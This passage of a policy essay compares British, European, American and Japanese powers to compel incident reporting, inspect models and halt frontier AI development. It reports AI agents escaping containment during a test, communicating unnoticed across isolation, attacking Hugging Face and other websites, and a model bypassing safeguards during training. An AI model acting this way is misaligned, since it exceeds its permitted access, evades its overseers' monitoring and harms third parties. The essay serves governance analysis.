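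The United Kingdom does not yet place a general duty on developers to report such incidents. ITPro reports that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If the agents attacked a hospital, the hospital would have to report it, but the agents' developer would not unless ministers designated the developer a critical supplier under the bill. In Japan, companies can describe their safety practices through the G7's reporting framework. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) counts 25 organisations that had done so by March 2026, nine of them Japanese companies. But these reports cover how organisations manage risk in general, so the government would not learn about a particular escape from them.

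A reporting deadline also starts only when the developer learns of the event, so a deadline of five days, or even 24 hours, is of little use if the developer is not monitoring its agents closely enough to know that they have left. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing.

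### Inspecting a model and stopping it

The European Commission can inspect a model, including its source code, and order a dangerous model off the European market. But it has no explicit power to halt training, so a company could withdraw a model from sale and keep developing its successor in California.

The European fine is large enough to matter to the biggest developers. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million alternative exceeds the turnover-based maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is much smaller, although a company that broke several promises in its framework could face several penalties.

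The strongest federal power in the United States is export control, which Congress did not design for this purpose. Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 showed that export controls can in effect force a model off the market within hours. They would not stop a company from training a model with American staff or running agents inside its own data centre. Courts may offer another route. The law firm TLT (2026) reports that Florida is seeking restrictions on OpenAI's future model development as part of a child safety lawsuit. If a judge agreed, Florida would obtain restrictions that no American statute lets an official order, but on grounds unrelated to loss of control.

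British MPs have proposed an amendment to the cyber bill that would let the government shut down data centres and computer systems if an AI system posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security (Computer Weekly, *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*). The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the Lords, but the government resisted his amendment on the grounds that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" (quoted in Mondaq, *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*).

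The amendments were about switching off particular AI systems in an emergency. Hospitals and banks depend on AI, which is a good reason not to switch off AI in general, but a weaker objection to this narrower power. The harder problem is that closing a data centre in Britain doesn't stop agents running on servers in the United States. The power would be useful mainly against copies that had spread to British computers.

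### What officials did after July 2026

In late August the Commission sent developers its first binding requests for information under the AI Act. It can fine a company that ignores these requests or gives incomplete or misleading answers. It probably could not fine OpenAI for the July attack itself, because the Act's article on fines did not apply until 2 August. By early December the Commission had not announced any fines under the rules on general-purpose models or publicly ordered any developer to withdraw a model.

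US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in in September. A congressional inquiry can bring out documents and embarrass a company, but it can't impose a fine or take a model off the market. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so it can't have been caused by the attack, although investigators may have started examining the attack since. The agency can compel companies to hand over documents, but it generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, only for breaking a specific rule or an earlier order.

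Sanger and Volz wrote in mid-September that there had been "almost no substantive response" in Washington to the summer's warnings. That was a fair description of the executive branch but a little harsh on Congress, where members had published a bill within days of the attack. In June, the Commerce Department had used its harshest power against Anthropic because of a reported way to get around a model's safeguards. It announced nothing comparable against OpenAI, whose agents had broken into another company.

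House Democrats also proposed a select committee on AI if they won the House, according to Sanger and Volz. The Democrats won it in November. Such a committee would address one practical obstacle that Sanger and Volz describe, which is that no existing committee is responsible for AI as a whole.

The British government did not announce its main measures until October. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said the country had to prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents "act beyond their instructions". He announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents of this kind, and a review of whether the cyber bill could better protect essential services. According to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), the government would also look at how organisations could identify and report near misses.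 But the clause on AI agents that ministers tabled a week later leaves such reporting voluntary, as Miller complained.

Some peers wanted more. Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, and Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience to cover the whole economy. The government rejected a single regulator.

Japan's government took no public enforcement action against OpenAI and had no penalties to threaten. Its main step was to begin reviewing Japan's AI Act in late October. The review may lead to legal duties and penalties in 2027.

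### The Commons committee's ten gaps

The most detailed official criticism of these arrangements came from British MPs. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a hearing on 13 October at which former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and questioned the AI Security Institute and senior officials. The companies said they would not release unsafe models, but according to the Society for Computers & Law, the evidence showed that they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them.

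The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British safeguards:

1. no definition of which harms are unacceptable and how much risk is too much
2. no statutory power to get access to models
3. no independent verification of developers' safety claims
4. too little control over training, containment and use inside the company
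5. no duty to produce evidence of safety before release
6. no compulsory reporting of incidents
7. no power to restrict or halt a model
8. weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as published weights
9. inadequate rules on liability and redress
10. too little protection for whistleblowers

In the July attack, OpenAI's containment failed during a test, before any release. A British official would have had no right to a report or to examine the model, and no power to stop OpenAI from running the test again. The committee therefore wants safeguards to apply during development as well as after release. It asks for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator with power to pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody can control. The power to pause training would go beyond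 the Commission's explicit powers.

The proposal leaves the hardest decision, how much risk is acceptable, to ministers. The institute would give them technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limit they set. The committee is right that elected politicians should make this decision instead of the companies, but governments have found it difficult. They promised shared thresholds in Seoul and did not produce them for the Paris summit.

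The committee acknowledges that jurisdiction is also a problem, because most developers of the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China. A British regulator could order Google DeepMind to pause a training run in London, but could pressure OpenAI only by threatening its access to the British market. This is presumably why the committee also wants an international convention on AI safety and has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure one during its G20 presidency in 2027. The government usually answers select committee reports within two months, so its response is due around mid-January.

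### Budgets and staff

Legal powers are of little use without people who can test a model. The American testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Associated Press (2026) puts its budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies about $80 million for the British institute. The bill that Representative Jay Obernolte hoped the House would pass before January would raise the American body's budget to $100 million.

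The British institute is also about to grow. Narayan counted more than 100 technical specialists there in October, and the Japanese government put the institute's total staff at about 200 in late 2025. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports an additional £120 million for the institute in the October Budget. The article does not give the period the money covers, but the sum exceeds the institute's annual budget, based on the Associated Press's figures.

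Japan's institute has a lot of money for its size. According to Esa Koskinen, it had 31 staff in April 2026 and a supplementary budget of about $56 million for the fiscal year that had just ended. That is more than five times the American body's annual budget, though the supplement is a one-off and may have to last several years.

The Commission has the strongest legal powers of these bodies, but its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began, far fewer than the British institute, which has no legal powers. The counts are not strictly comparable, because some include administrators and others only technical staff, and the Commission can give some of its work to outside experts.

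### How well voluntary access has worked

Defenders of weak powers say that voluntary arrangements are quicker to set up, that companies are more open with scientists who can't punish them, and that governments have obtained access to models without a law. The early record supports them. The British and American institutes jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, almost two years before the Commission could compel a developer to do anything. Institute scientists have found weaknesses that companies could fix before release, and a regulator that began with a dispute over its powers might have found none.

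Companies have also disclosed embarrassing incidents. Mondaq notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all reported cases in which their models showed they could carry out attacks without human instruction. OpenAI's role in the attack on Hugging Face became public within days of its discovery, so a legal deadline would have made little difference in that case.

But other incidents became public much later, including the takeover in May of a German website by OpenAI's agents. In September the public learned that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. A company may have good reasons to investigate before disclosing an incident, but the owners of other websites would want the warning sooner. A duty to report confidentially to officials would have helped in these cases, and it need not have delayed the company's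 investigation.

In September, the British institute lost access to new American models for 17 days, reportedly at the White House's request. This is stronger evidence against relying on goodwill, because voluntary access depends on the developer's government as well as the developer. Japan is even more exposed, since its July plan named no company that had agreed to give access.

The argument about openness is the best of the three, and it may still hold if the law changes. The Commons committee proposed a regulator separate from the AI Security Institute, so that the scientists who examine models would not also issue penalties. Companies might still withhold information if they expected the institute to share its findings with the regulator.

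It is too early to settle the matter from European experience. The Commission has had enforcement powers only since August and is known to have used them to request information, which is much easier than testing a model. A fairer comparison will be possible once the Commission demands access to a model that a developer would prefer not to share and has to find enough specialists to examine it.
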